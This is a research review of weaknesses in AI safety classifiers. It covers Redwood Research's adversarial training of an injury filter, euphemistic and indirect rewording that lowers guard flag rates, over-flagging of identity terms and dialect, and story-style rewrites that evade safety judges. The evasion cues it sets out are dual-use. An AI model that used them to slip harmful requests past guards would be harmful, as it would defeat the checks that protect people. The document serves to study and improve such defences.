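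All the misses were on four snippets. The researchers judged only one of them clearly injurious, a brief mention of a character who had died. The others weakly implied an injury, for example in a remark that a friend had not looked well the last time they met. None contained an author's note or advertising text. The test may have covered a narrow range of injuries, because the generator was trained on the alphabetical start of a fan fiction archive, where most stories were about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

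### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and adding them, with correct labels, to its training data. The team did this in three rounds:

- **Hand-written examples.** Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and its score was below 5%.
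- **Paraphrases.** GPT-3, a larger language model, reworded the hand-written examples, and the team kept the versions that the classifier accepted. People then labelled these again, because a paraphrase could lose the injury.
- **Tool-assisted rewrites.** Contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until its score fell. A search tool highlighted the words with most influence on the score and offered plausible replacements, ranked by their effect.

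The team trained one classifier without these examples and three more with one further set added each time. To keep the amount of data the same, they removed as many of the original snippets as they added. Ziegler and colleagues then compared all four on the ordinary test set:

| Classifier | Snippets added | Share of these labelled injurious | Threshold | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | False-positive rate |
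|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | – | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% |
| With hand-written examples | 1,492 | 46% | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases too | 12,514 | 21% | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% |
| With rewrites too | 4,904 | 62% | 0.180% | 2 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original classifier already missed so few injuries in them that even 100,000 snippets were too few to detect an improvement.

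It did make new failures harder to find. With the search tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval: 31 to 67 minutes). The contractors did not know which classifier they were attacking.

Doubling the time it took contractors to find a failure was a real but small gain for a project that had hoped to eliminate failures. Redwood Research put the cost of 13 minutes of a contractor's time at about $8, so finding a failure in the final classifier would have cost about $16.

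The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had evaded earlier versions. Rewrites that evaded the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Training had therefore removed some weaknesses, and most of those that remained had been there from the start.

The new failures also seemed less severe. One researcher rated the severity of ten rewrites aimed at each classifier, without knowing which classifier each rewrite targeted, and gave lower average ratings to those aimed at the more heavily trained classifiers. The worst rewrite against the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only hinted that a character's father had died. This is weak evidence, because there was only one rater and ten examples for each classifier.

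### Why the tenfold estimate for the search tool fell

In an early version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the search tool made finding failures ten times faster. The figure came from one contractor, who attacked a classifier trained on the hand-written examples and paraphrases. The contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool, but was much more frustrated without it and found only one in 3.5 hours.

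The slower rate is based on only one failure found, so luck could have changed it a great deal. Someone who finds a failure every 44 minutes on average has about a 5% chance of finding no more than one in 3.5 hours. This contractor may also have depended on the tool more than others would.

Later timings with more contractors showed much smaller gains. The tool cut the average time from 20 minutes to 13 for the original classifier and from 44 to 26 for the final one, so contractors worked about 1.5 and 1.7 times as fast. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project and comments online as dmz, rounded this to a twofold gain for the weak failures that contractors were finding. He had the impression that the tool helped the researchers much more when they looked for plain injuries, but the team did not measure this.

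### Three cues in the failures

Simple euphemisms and double negatives did not work at first, according to Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors. The contractors had more success with poetic descriptions of injuries and with stories that only implied an injury.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a story in which a plane drops a nuclear bomb, with the blast described poetically as a flower of light spreading through the air. The classifier gave this version a score of 37.91%, far too high to pass. Further changes made with the search tool lowered the score to 0.75%. Some made the wording milder, but others, such as renaming the aircraft, had no obvious connection with harm.

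The final score was just under the 0.8% threshold of Redwood's public demonstration, but the system would have rejected a sentence with that score at the paper's thresholds. The metaphor may have lowered the score, since literal descriptions of destruction scored very high, but it was not enough by itself to get the description of the blast past the filter.

Another example in the essay better shows how the classifier can miss an injury described gently. A character sits in a fire, and the sentence is so soothing that the essay's author nearly overlooked the injury. The classifier gave the sentence a score of 0.1%, below all four of the paper's thresholds.

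The second cue is the author's note, a message from a fan fiction writer to readers. The demonstration produced a list of possible continuations for the bomb story, and the only one that passed the filter was a note saying that this was the writer's first piece of fan fiction. Astral Codex Ten concluded that author's notes are "the least violent genre of text".

The classifier was right to pass the note, since nobody gets hurt in it. The example shows that a note can score lower than story sentences, but not that adding a note to a violent sentence would lower that sentence's score. Not all stock text passed. The filter rejected another item on the same list, a garbled disclaimer that mentioned nuclear weapons.

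The generator learned to write author's notes from the raw fan fiction archive, which was full of them, and the filter then selected the notes. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that "we didn't actually fine-tune the generator" against the classifier. The essay also suggests that the generator had discovered the notes as a way to satisfy the filter, which is a common misreading.

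Selection alone can greatly increase the share of notes in the system's output, even if the generator doesn't write them more often. Suppose 2% of the generator's sentences are notes, and the classifier passes 90% of notes but only 3% of other sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, 18 notes and about 29 others pass, so notes make up 38% of the output.

Redwood Research originally planned a second step in which the generator would learn from the classifier's scores. A generator trained this way could have learned to write more notes. Redwood dropped the step after deciding that its main benefit would be to save the computing time spent on rejected sentences.

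The third pattern combined a romantic opening with a sudden death and unrelated promotional text. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), by Redwood Research, includes an example that a team member built after the paper appeared. Two lovers talk quietly about flowers and a garden. The next sentence says explicitly that the man suffers a gruesome injury and dies instantly, then gives his last words, which read like fragments of an advertisement for security equipment. The classifier gave this passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

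The example took about 40 minutes to find. The researcher chose many of the words in the dying man's speech from the tool's suggestions, over several passes. The speech may resemble an advertisement because advertising words lowered the score, even if nobody set out to write one.

Astral Codex Ten describes other failures with the same structure. One example replaces the promotional text with a long string of sexual phrases, like the spam some websites use to attract search engines. The classifier gave this text a score of 0.04%, although it too states plainly that a man is injured and dies. The essay suggests that the romance and the spam gave the classifier several other genres to assign the text to, and that these outweighed the few words about the death.

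### What could have caused the failures

People found these failures by searching for low scores, not by removing one cue at a time. The team reported no scores for the romantic example with the promotional text removed, or with that text kept and the opening changed. The examples therefore suggest causes but do not prove them, and controlled tests of each cue came from other studies.

Spurious cues are the most natural explanation for the low scores on plainly stated deaths. The phrase "died instantly" states the harm outright, and the classifier caught nearly all the injuries in ordinary stories, so something else in the text must have lowered the score. Because most of the injuries in its training data occurred in fights, the classifier could have learned to treat romance or advertising as evidence of safety. But the search tool could also have found arbitrary combinations of words that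 lowered the score for no general reason. The odd effect of the aircraft names fits that explanation better.

Other failures come from the classifier's limited ability. In one of Surge AI's examples, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs. In the next sentence the timer runs out, but the injury isn't described, so the classifier has to infer it. A model with 304 million parameters may be too small to do that reliably, whatever cues it has learned.

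Early on, Redwood Research checked what language models understood by giving them stories with implied injuries and looking at how they continued them. In one case, only the largest version of GPT-3 wrote as if the character had been hurt, while the smaller models carried on as if nothing bad had happened. In another, the story said that a gunshot had the expected effect. Redwood's own generator continued as if someone had been hit, but a classifier that predated those in the paper had marked the sentence as harmless. At least one model could therefore infer the injury, though that classifier may not have been able to.

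The adversarial examples were often poor training data. The team had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way was to make the injury barely noticeable. At the start of the tool-assisted round, labellers answered "Yes" for 40% of the rewrites, "Unsure" for 30% and "No" for 30%. The "Yes" share later rose to 70%, but many of those rewrites were still borderline. Training on faint hints of injury may do little to correct the classifier's scores for plainly described deaths in romantic scenes.

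Borderline examples also make the timings harder to interpret. A misunderstanding with the labelling company removed the "Unsure" option from the final tests, so labellers had to answer "Yes" or "No" even when undecided. They disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. Another reader might therefore not have counted some of the failures that took contractors 26 minutes to find.

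The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' style. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from telltale signs in the contractors' examples, and noted that it had updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites. In Filan's interview, Ziegler said that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies. Recognising their style would have helped in training, because 62% of the rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of the original snippets. In trying to remove failures, the team would then have introduced a new spurious cue, which would make the contractors' later rewrites harder to get past the classifier without improving its detection of injuries in other texts.

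A follow-up experiment limits how strong that cue can have been. Redwood Research scored the held-out rewrites again with a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, and the classifier rated more than 99% of them as harmless. Although 79% of the rewrites in the training set had a positive label (a figure that probably includes "Unsure"), the classifier had not learned to classify rewrites as injurious with any confidence.

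This is compatible with the gains at the strict threshold. If training raised a rewrite's score from 0.1% to 1%, the system would start rejecting it, but the classifier would still rate it as almost certainly safe. Either a weak learned association between the contractors' style and injury or a slight improvement in detecting injuries could produce such a change, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The model did fail to fit the new examples, which supports the view that it was too small or had too few of them. Writing as dmz, Ziegler noted that 4,900 labels are not many for a model of this size and guessed that GPT-3 would do quite a bit better.

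The classifier's failures need more than one explanation. Limited ability best explains why it missed implied injuries, which account for most of its misses on ordinary stories. Spurious cues are a more likely cause where it missed a death that the text states outright. The borderline examples and the attackers' style help explain why three rounds of training did so little to fix either problem.

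Redwood Research later said its first announcement had been too positive, and added a notice to it. The team thought the project had fallen well short of its aim, but that the team's own choices may have caused this, so the result did not show that adversarial training cannot work. It recommended paying contractors for the most blatant failures and retraining the classifier after many small batches of examples. It also proposed counting only vividly described injuries, so that a model could not fail just by missing an implication. The team moved on to simpler tasks where a program could check every answer.

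## Gentle words on harmful text and harsh words on harmless text

Redwood's contractors made whatever changes lowered the classifier's score, so their examples mix gentle wording with other cues. Researchers have since tested vocabulary separately, by rewording harmful requests and by collecting harmless texts that contain alarming words. Both kinds of test check for reliance on alarming words, which can make a classifier miss harmful texts that lack them and flag harmless texts that contain them.

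### Euphemism, coded words and implied harm

A harmful text can lack alarming words for several reasons:

- **Euphemism.** The writer uses a mild expression whose meaning most readers know.
- **Coded words.** The writer uses a word with a second meaning that readers must already know. In twentieth-century America, for example, "a friend of Dorothy" could mean a gay man. A dog whistle is a coded expression that sounds ordinary to most people but carries another message, often a hateful one, to part of the audience.
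- **Implied harm.** No word or phrase stands for the harm, and readers have to infer it from the situation.

A classifier that misses a familiar euphemism has probably learned a shortcut, because the phrase will have appeared in the language model's training data often enough for the model to learn its meaning. Missing a coded word more often shows a lack of knowledge, since the code may be rare or newer than the training data. Missing an implied harm can have either cause. One way to tell which is to prompt the same model to explain the text. If it explains the harm correctly but still classifies the text as safe, the error comes from how it reaches a verdict rather than from a lack of knowledge.

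Early research on "euphemism detection" was mostly about coded words. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, looked for innocent words in places where a language model would predict the name of something forbidden, such as a drug. This method works out a code from the surrounding sentence, so it needs examples of the code in use.

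Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. GPT-3's ability to identify them varied widely by type and target group. An automatic detector also gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when a dog whistle replaced a slur or a group's usual name. GPT-3's uneven results suggest that missing knowledge explains part of the problem, but a list of dog whistles would not fully solve it, because many are also ordinary words with harmless uses.

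Implied harm was difficult for older toxicity classifiers too. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with a reward for toxic replies that avoided overtly toxic wording. One classifier missed 90% of the model's toxic replies. That figure is close to a worst case, because the model was trained to produce replies of this kind.

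Small current guards make similar mistakes. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, checked some of the errors of their own 0.3-billion-parameter guard by hand. The harmful prompts it missed included some that implied harm without the usual keywords and others that put a request inside a long story. The researchers gave examples but did not count how often each kind occurred.

### One request at three levels of explicitness

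Karne made the most detailed measurements of how wording affects current guards, using three versions of each of 647 harmful requests. The indirect version implies the request's aim, and the direct version states it in plain, neutral words. The blunt version states it without softening and may add charged words, name the victim or mention that the act is illegal. The requests came from public benchmarks, with 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench.

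Each original request served unchanged as the version at its own level, and Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect versions.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each new version kept the original's request, goal and details. They also scored explicitness from 1 to 10, and the average score had to rise by at least two points from each level to the next. The model rewrote any set that failed either check, which happened for 242 of the 647 requests. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67. The largest group dropped was 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the model refused to reword.

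The same model wrote the new versions and helped to judge them, so the human check is important. Two annotators each independently read 100 sets of three versions in shuffled order. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Guessing would produce the intended order in 17% of sets. The human check therefore supports the difference between indirect wording and the rest much better than the one between direct and blunt.

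Each guard's threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, stayed the same for all three versions. The guards flagged these shares of the 647 requests:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Minimum flip rate, blunt to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 22% |

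The last column is calculated from the others. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, so softer wording must have turned at least 79 of every 94 correct verdicts (84%) into misses. The true flip rate would be higher if the model also flagged some indirect versions whose blunt versions it had missed.

Most of the increase in flag rates comes from the change from indirect to direct wording, which adds 15 to 62 percentage points depending on the guard. The change from direct to blunt wording adds 2 to 17 points. The direct versions contain no charged vocabulary, so naming the act seems to affect these guards more than harsh language does. Length alone does not explain the pattern. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, and were flagged least, but the guards flagged the blunt versions more often than the direct ones even though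 the blunt versions were longer (32 tokens against 20).

Activation probes showed the same pattern. A linear probe flagged 43% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, flagged 45% and 99%.

The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others. Nearly all its high scores were almost exactly 1, so the threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1, and some verdicts depended on numerical noise. The guard changed its verdict between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, and Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. Its flag rate varied least with wording, but it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests.

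### Why AUROC hid much of the effect

WildGuard missed 46% of the indirect versions but still had an AUROC of 0.96 on them. False-positive rates below 1% account for only a hundredth of the area that AUROC measures, so a guard that catches 54% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1% could have an AUROC as high as 0.995 (0.01 × 0.54 + 0.99 × 1).

Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70 on indirect ones, because it scored many indirect requests below ordinary harmless prompts. Its failure is mainly in ranking, while WildGuard's is mainly in where the threshold is set.

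Allowing more false alarms helped WildGuard more than Llama Guard 3. Karne tested both guards on 344 requests that a chat model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, WildGuard let through 177 of them and Llama Guard 3 let through 321. At 10% false alarms, WildGuard let through 39 and Llama Guard 3 let through 272.

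The choice of ordinary prompts also affects these results. Karne repeated the calibration with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second collection of real conversations. The original thresholds had flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of its prompts, so Karne reset them to bring false alarms back down to 1%. WildGuard then let through 258 of the 344 requests, and Qwen3Guard let through 330 instead of 245.

Karne sent every version to the chat model Gemma-4-31B eight times. Gemma gave at least some of the requested help with a harmful request in 12 cases when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect. Softer wording made the model more likely to answer and the guards less likely to flag the request. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but only 4% of those Gemma answered. A second chat model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27 blunt requests and 482 indirect ones.

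### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Indirect requests still drew harmful answers from Gemma. This is Karne's reply to critics who could argue that such requests are milder and that a guard is right to give them lower scores. Two automatic graders compared Gemma's answers with the original requests, not the softened versions Gemma had received. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read 200 of the answers. One judged 194 of them harmful, and the other rated 198 and judged all of them harmful.

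This is good evidence that the softened requests still asked for the same help. It also shows that a language model could understand them, since Gemma's answers were useful to someone with the original aim. But it covers only the requests that Gemma answered, and three of the four guards are smaller than Gemma, so they might fail to understand requests that Gemma understood.

Other results from Karne's study suggest that Qwen3Guard, at least, relies on a shortcut. Changing only its internal activations was enough to reverse its verdicts, and brief retraining on reworded requests sharply raised its recall, which would be surprising if it could not interpret indirect wording.

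The critic's argument is stronger if a policy concerns the asker's intentions. Novelists, students and worried parents may ask about dangerous subjects indirectly more often than bluntly. An indirect request could then be weaker evidence of bad intentions, even if a harmful answer would be just as useful to an attacker.

Some indirect versions in the experiment changed more than individual words, using a hypothetical case, a fictional frame or an innocent-sounding reason for asking. The flag rates therefore measure the combined effect of euphemism and framing, and Karne did not report the two effects separately.

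### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Three public tests are widely used to look for the opposite error:

- **XSTest** has 250 harmless prompts that contain words typical of harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts for comparison.
- **OR-Bench** has about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but should be safe to answer. Language models wrote them and checked that they were harmless, so the labels may share the models' own biases.
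- **NotInject** has 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three words that are common in prompt injection attacks, such as "ignore".

A guard can also score well on such a test by using a different shortcut. Karne observes that OR-Bench prompts often approach a sensitive subject indirectly, as do many attempts to get round a safeguard. A guard could avoid false alarms on OR-Bench by treating indirect wording as safe, but it would then miss more harmful requests.

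At the strict thresholds that Karne used, current guards did well on XSTest. WildGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 1.6% and gpt-oss-safeguard 4.0%. But these are the same thresholds at which the guards missed so many indirect requests. When Karne loosened Qwen3Guard's threshold, it caught more of them and also flagged more of XSTest's harmless prompts:

| Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
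|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 45% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 62% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 68% | 11.2% |

The middle column covers 105 indirect requests that Gemma answered. At a threshold that catches about two-thirds of the harmful requests, Qwen3Guard wrongly flags one in nine XSTest prompts.

Guards look worse at the more common threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold to test guards on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of the prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 20% when its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%.

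ShieldGemma 27B had the fewest false alarms on PHTest, at 2%. But its F1 score averaged only 36 out of 100 on six benchmarks that include harmful text, compared with 83 for Qwen3Guard. This suggests that ShieldGemma raised few false alarms because it flagged very little text, harmful or not.

NotInject produced fewer false alarms, but they became more common as the number of trigger words in a prompt increased. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 113 prompts with one trigger word, one of those with two and four of those with three. Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, flagged two, six and twelve, respectively. All the guards in this comparison look for harmful content in general. Detectors built specifically for prompt injection did much worse in NotInject's original evaluation, where their accuracy fell to about 60%.

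### How much one phrase can change a verdict

Lek and colleagues showed guards the XSTest prompts a tenth at a time to see which part of a prompt changed the score. The scores of several guards, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty when a single short fragment appeared. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it to another part of the prompt could reverse the verdict. A sudden jump can be correct, since a few words sometimes make clear what a person wants, but moving a phrase without changing the request should not change the verdict.

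Alarming words can change a guard's verdict even when they are outside the text it is judging. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to classify only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points, WildGuard's by 31 and Llama Guard 3's by 21. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, barely changed.

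Training data affects how strongly a classifier reacts to single words. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same small text classifier on three datasets and tested each version on XSTest. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 38.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.4% for ToxicChat and 5.6% for WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which may explain part of the difference.

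Islam and Surdeanu also trained classifiers to mark the words that justified an "unsafe" verdict, then masked the word each classifier marked most confidently. Masking lowered the F1 score from 86.5 to 66.7 for a classifier trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, but only from 87.1 to 83.3 for one trained and tested on WildGuardMix. Together with the XSTest results, this suggests that the classifier trained on Aegis 2.0 relied more heavily on individual words than the other did. The drop in score alone doesn't prove that a classifier used a shortcut, because masking one word in a short prompt can remove the harmful meaning along with the cue.

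Some errors on these benchmarks are in the labels. When Zaratiana and colleagues checked their guard's mistakes, they found some real false alarms, including a question about charging people for a newsletter, which the guard classified as non-violent crime. But they also found a question about how to "wipe out the competition" that the benchmark had labelled unsafe. The guard's verdict of safe was counted as an error, even though the violent phrase was a figure of speech. Other "unsafe" examples were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", whose labels came from longer conversations that were not included in the guard's input, so no classifier could judge them correctly from the text alone. Zaratiana and colleagues had an interest in excusing their own guard's errors, and they did not say how many labels they thought were wrong.

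### Why toxicity classifiers flagged the names of groups

Earlier classifiers for moderating online comments had the same problem. They often flagged harmless comments that contained identity terms (words for groups of people, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women"). This could silence people for mentioning who they were.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, trained the language model BERT to detect toxic comments, using four collections of posts from Twitter, Wikipedia and a white supremacist forum. BERT flagged the statement "men and women are segregated in mosques" as toxic, although it attacks nobody. In all four collections, among comments containing identity terms, the harmless ones that BERT flagged tended to be more factual and less opinionated than the toxic ones it flagged.

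The cause was largely the mix of comments in the training data. People who attack a group usually name it, while harmless comments cover many subjects and rarely mention any one group. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found that "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia dataset but only 0.5% of all comments. A classifier trained on those comments could learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity even if every label was correct.

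In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) measured a similar imbalance in comments from the Civil Comments platform that human raters had scored for toxicity. For about 405,000 of these, the raters had also marked which groups each mentioned. Of the comments that mentioned a group, 14.9% were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others.

These figures are enough to calculate the weight a simple classifier would learn. The odds of toxicity are 0.175 for comments that mention a group and 0.073 for the rest, so a mention multiplies the odds by 2.4 and adds ln(2.4) = 0.88 to the log-odds. Suppose the other words in a harmless but heated comment give it log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% probability of being toxic. Mentioning a group raises this to 59%, enough to flag the comment at a threshold of 50%.

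The classifiers that Reichert and colleagues trained on this data had false-positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mentioned a group as for other comments. The pattern held for logistic regression and several neural networks, so it did not come from one type of model.

Removing identity terms from the input would be a poor solution. An attack on a religious group usually has to name the group, so the name helps distinguish the attack from general rudeness. Zhao and colleagues make this point against debiasing methods that train a classifier to rely less on these terms.

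### African American English and the annotators' judgement

Classifiers can also over-flag text in a dialect such as African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. "He be working", for example, means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. Some words that are rude in other varieties of English can be neutral or friendly in African American English, and annotators who do not know the dialect may mark them as offensive.

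*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when it was written in the dialect or when its author identified as African American.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether the annotators' judgements contributed to this. They told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those annotators were significantly less likely than others to call the same tweets offensive. The experiment does not rule out that the way researchers had collected the tweets also contributed. A search for slurs, for example, would also find friendly uses of the same words within a community.

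Errors by annotators are harder to detect than an unbalanced sample. If the labels are correct but harmless mentions of a group are rare, comparing false-positive rates between groups can reveal the problem, as it did for Reichert and colleagues. If the labels are wrong, the comparison can miss the problem because it relies on those labels. Suppose annotators mark 200 of 1,000 harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, and a classifier learns to flag exactly those 200. Its measured false-positive rate for the dialect would be zero, although it wrongly flags 20% of the tweets. Finding the error would require new labels from people who know the dialect.

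## Stories, news, coursework and other genres

A harmful text can keep its alarming words and still get past a classifier if it looks like a kind of text that is usually harmless. Genre is harder to test than vocabulary because it consists of many features that change together. It is also harder to dismiss as a spurious cue, because many policies make exceptions for fiction, journalism, art or teaching.

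### What marks a genre

Readers can usually recognise a genre within a sentence or two, from marks such as these:

| Mark | Story | News report | Coursework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A chapter heading or a scene | A dateline and the main event | A numbered question or a learning objective |
| Tense | Mostly past | Past, with present-tense headlines | Present, with commands such as "explain" |
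| Layout | Paragraphs and dialogue | Short paragraphs, main facts first | Lists, with marks in brackets |
| Register | Descriptive and figurative | Impersonal, with named sources | Formal and explanatory |
| Stock characters | The detective, the wicked uncle | Officials and eyewitnesses | Student A, or a man buying sixty melons |

Style is only part of a genre. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) uses a scheme from journalism research in which hard news, such as politics and crime, differs from entertainment news in topic, focus and style. Rewriting celebrity gossip in a sober tone changes its style, but a classifier could still recognise the topic.

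A classifier can learn that a genre is safe if its training data contains many harmless examples and few harmful ones. A dataset of chatbot conversations might include thousands of harmless stories and only a handful of harmful ones. A classifier trained on it would then treat dialogue and chapter headings as evidence of safety, as Redwood's injury classifier may have done with authors' notes in fan fiction.

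Several weak cues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a text has five marks of a story, one of them a chapter heading, and each is twice as common in harmless training texts as in harmful ones. In naive Bayes, each mark subtracts ln(2) = 0.69 from the log-odds of harm, so together they subtract 3.5, which lowers an 88% probability of harm to 19%. Removing only the chapter heading would undo a fifth of the change in log-odds, so a paired edit of one mark can miss most of the effect. Rewriting the whole text captures more of the effect but also changes the length and vocabulary.

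### Harmful replies rewritten as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote whole replies to test four safety judges: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and the classifier released with HarmBench. They took 100 model replies from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, half judged harmful and half harmless by a majority of three human annotators. Another language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. It was instructed to change only the style and keep the information and keywords.

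To check that the rewriting had preserved the labels, Eiras and colleagues asked human annotators to label the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news versions.

The judges' verdicts changed more than the human ones:

| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | List | News | Story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Story |
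|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Story style raised the miss rate on harmful replies by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.20 for ShieldGemma. For WildGuard, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.12, but its table shows a rise of 0.10, from 0.02 to 0.12. The rise in the table amounts to only five of the 50 harmful replies and could be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger rises in the other two judges. HarmBench's classifier must have missed at least 12 of the 44 harmful replies it had previously caught, or 27%, and ShieldGemma at least 10 of 25, or 40%.

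The list versions raised every judge's overall accuracy by only one or two replies in 100. News style clearly affected only HarmBench's classifier, which missed six more harmful replies.

The three judges that missed more harmful replies in story form also flagged fewer harmless ones, as would happen if story features lowered the scores of both. A lower threshold for stories might then recover some of the misses. Llama Guard 3 did the opposite, flagging three more harmless replies in story form and missing one fewer harmful reply.

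The rewriting model had to keep the keywords, so gentler vocabulary does not obviously explain the misses. In the example Eiras and colleagues print, the story version adds ominous words about chaos and destruction. But it also presents the information through metaphors and short scenes, which could make it harder for a weak model to follow. The experiment does not separate the effect of this difficulty from that of a learned association between stories and safety. Verse and other literary forms have also lowered detection rates.

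Later studies show that judges remain sensitive to how a reply is written, though none isolates genre. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies to adversarial prompts and on replies from models other than those used to validate the judges. The judges often ranked harmful and harmless replies at close to chance, partly because the language of the replies was unfamiliar. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on paraphrases and translations of the same reply.

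Zhou and colleagues found smaller effects when they added text around a reply instead of rewriting it. Most of their judges' verdicts barely changed, and additions that changed only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts, even for the more vulnerable judges. Adding text is a milder change than turning a whole reply into a story, so these results don't show that newer judges would resist a full rewrite. Some of the indirect requests in Karne's study were framed as fiction, so genre may partly explain why current guards flagged indirect requests at low rates.

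### Detectors that learned a publisher's style

Fake news detectors provide more evidence on genre, because the real and fake articles in their training data often come from different publishers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a widely used collection of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a naive Bayes classifier, that name alone would add 7.8 to the log-odds that an article is real.

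Besides removing the name, Verma removed duplicate articles and the subject labels, which identified the two classes perfectly. A simple classifier's F1 score still fell only from 99.4 to 98.1, and it was 92.6 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the most weight. The remaining signal was spread across the agency's habits of wording and editing, so no short list of words could account for it.

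The same classifier did no better on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, than a rule that always gave the more common label. Its AUROC was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. LIAR's texts are also much shorter than news articles, which may explain some of the failure. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored higher than the simple classifier on the original collection, but its average precision, a measure of ranking, fell more when the test articles covered new topics (12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simple classifier).

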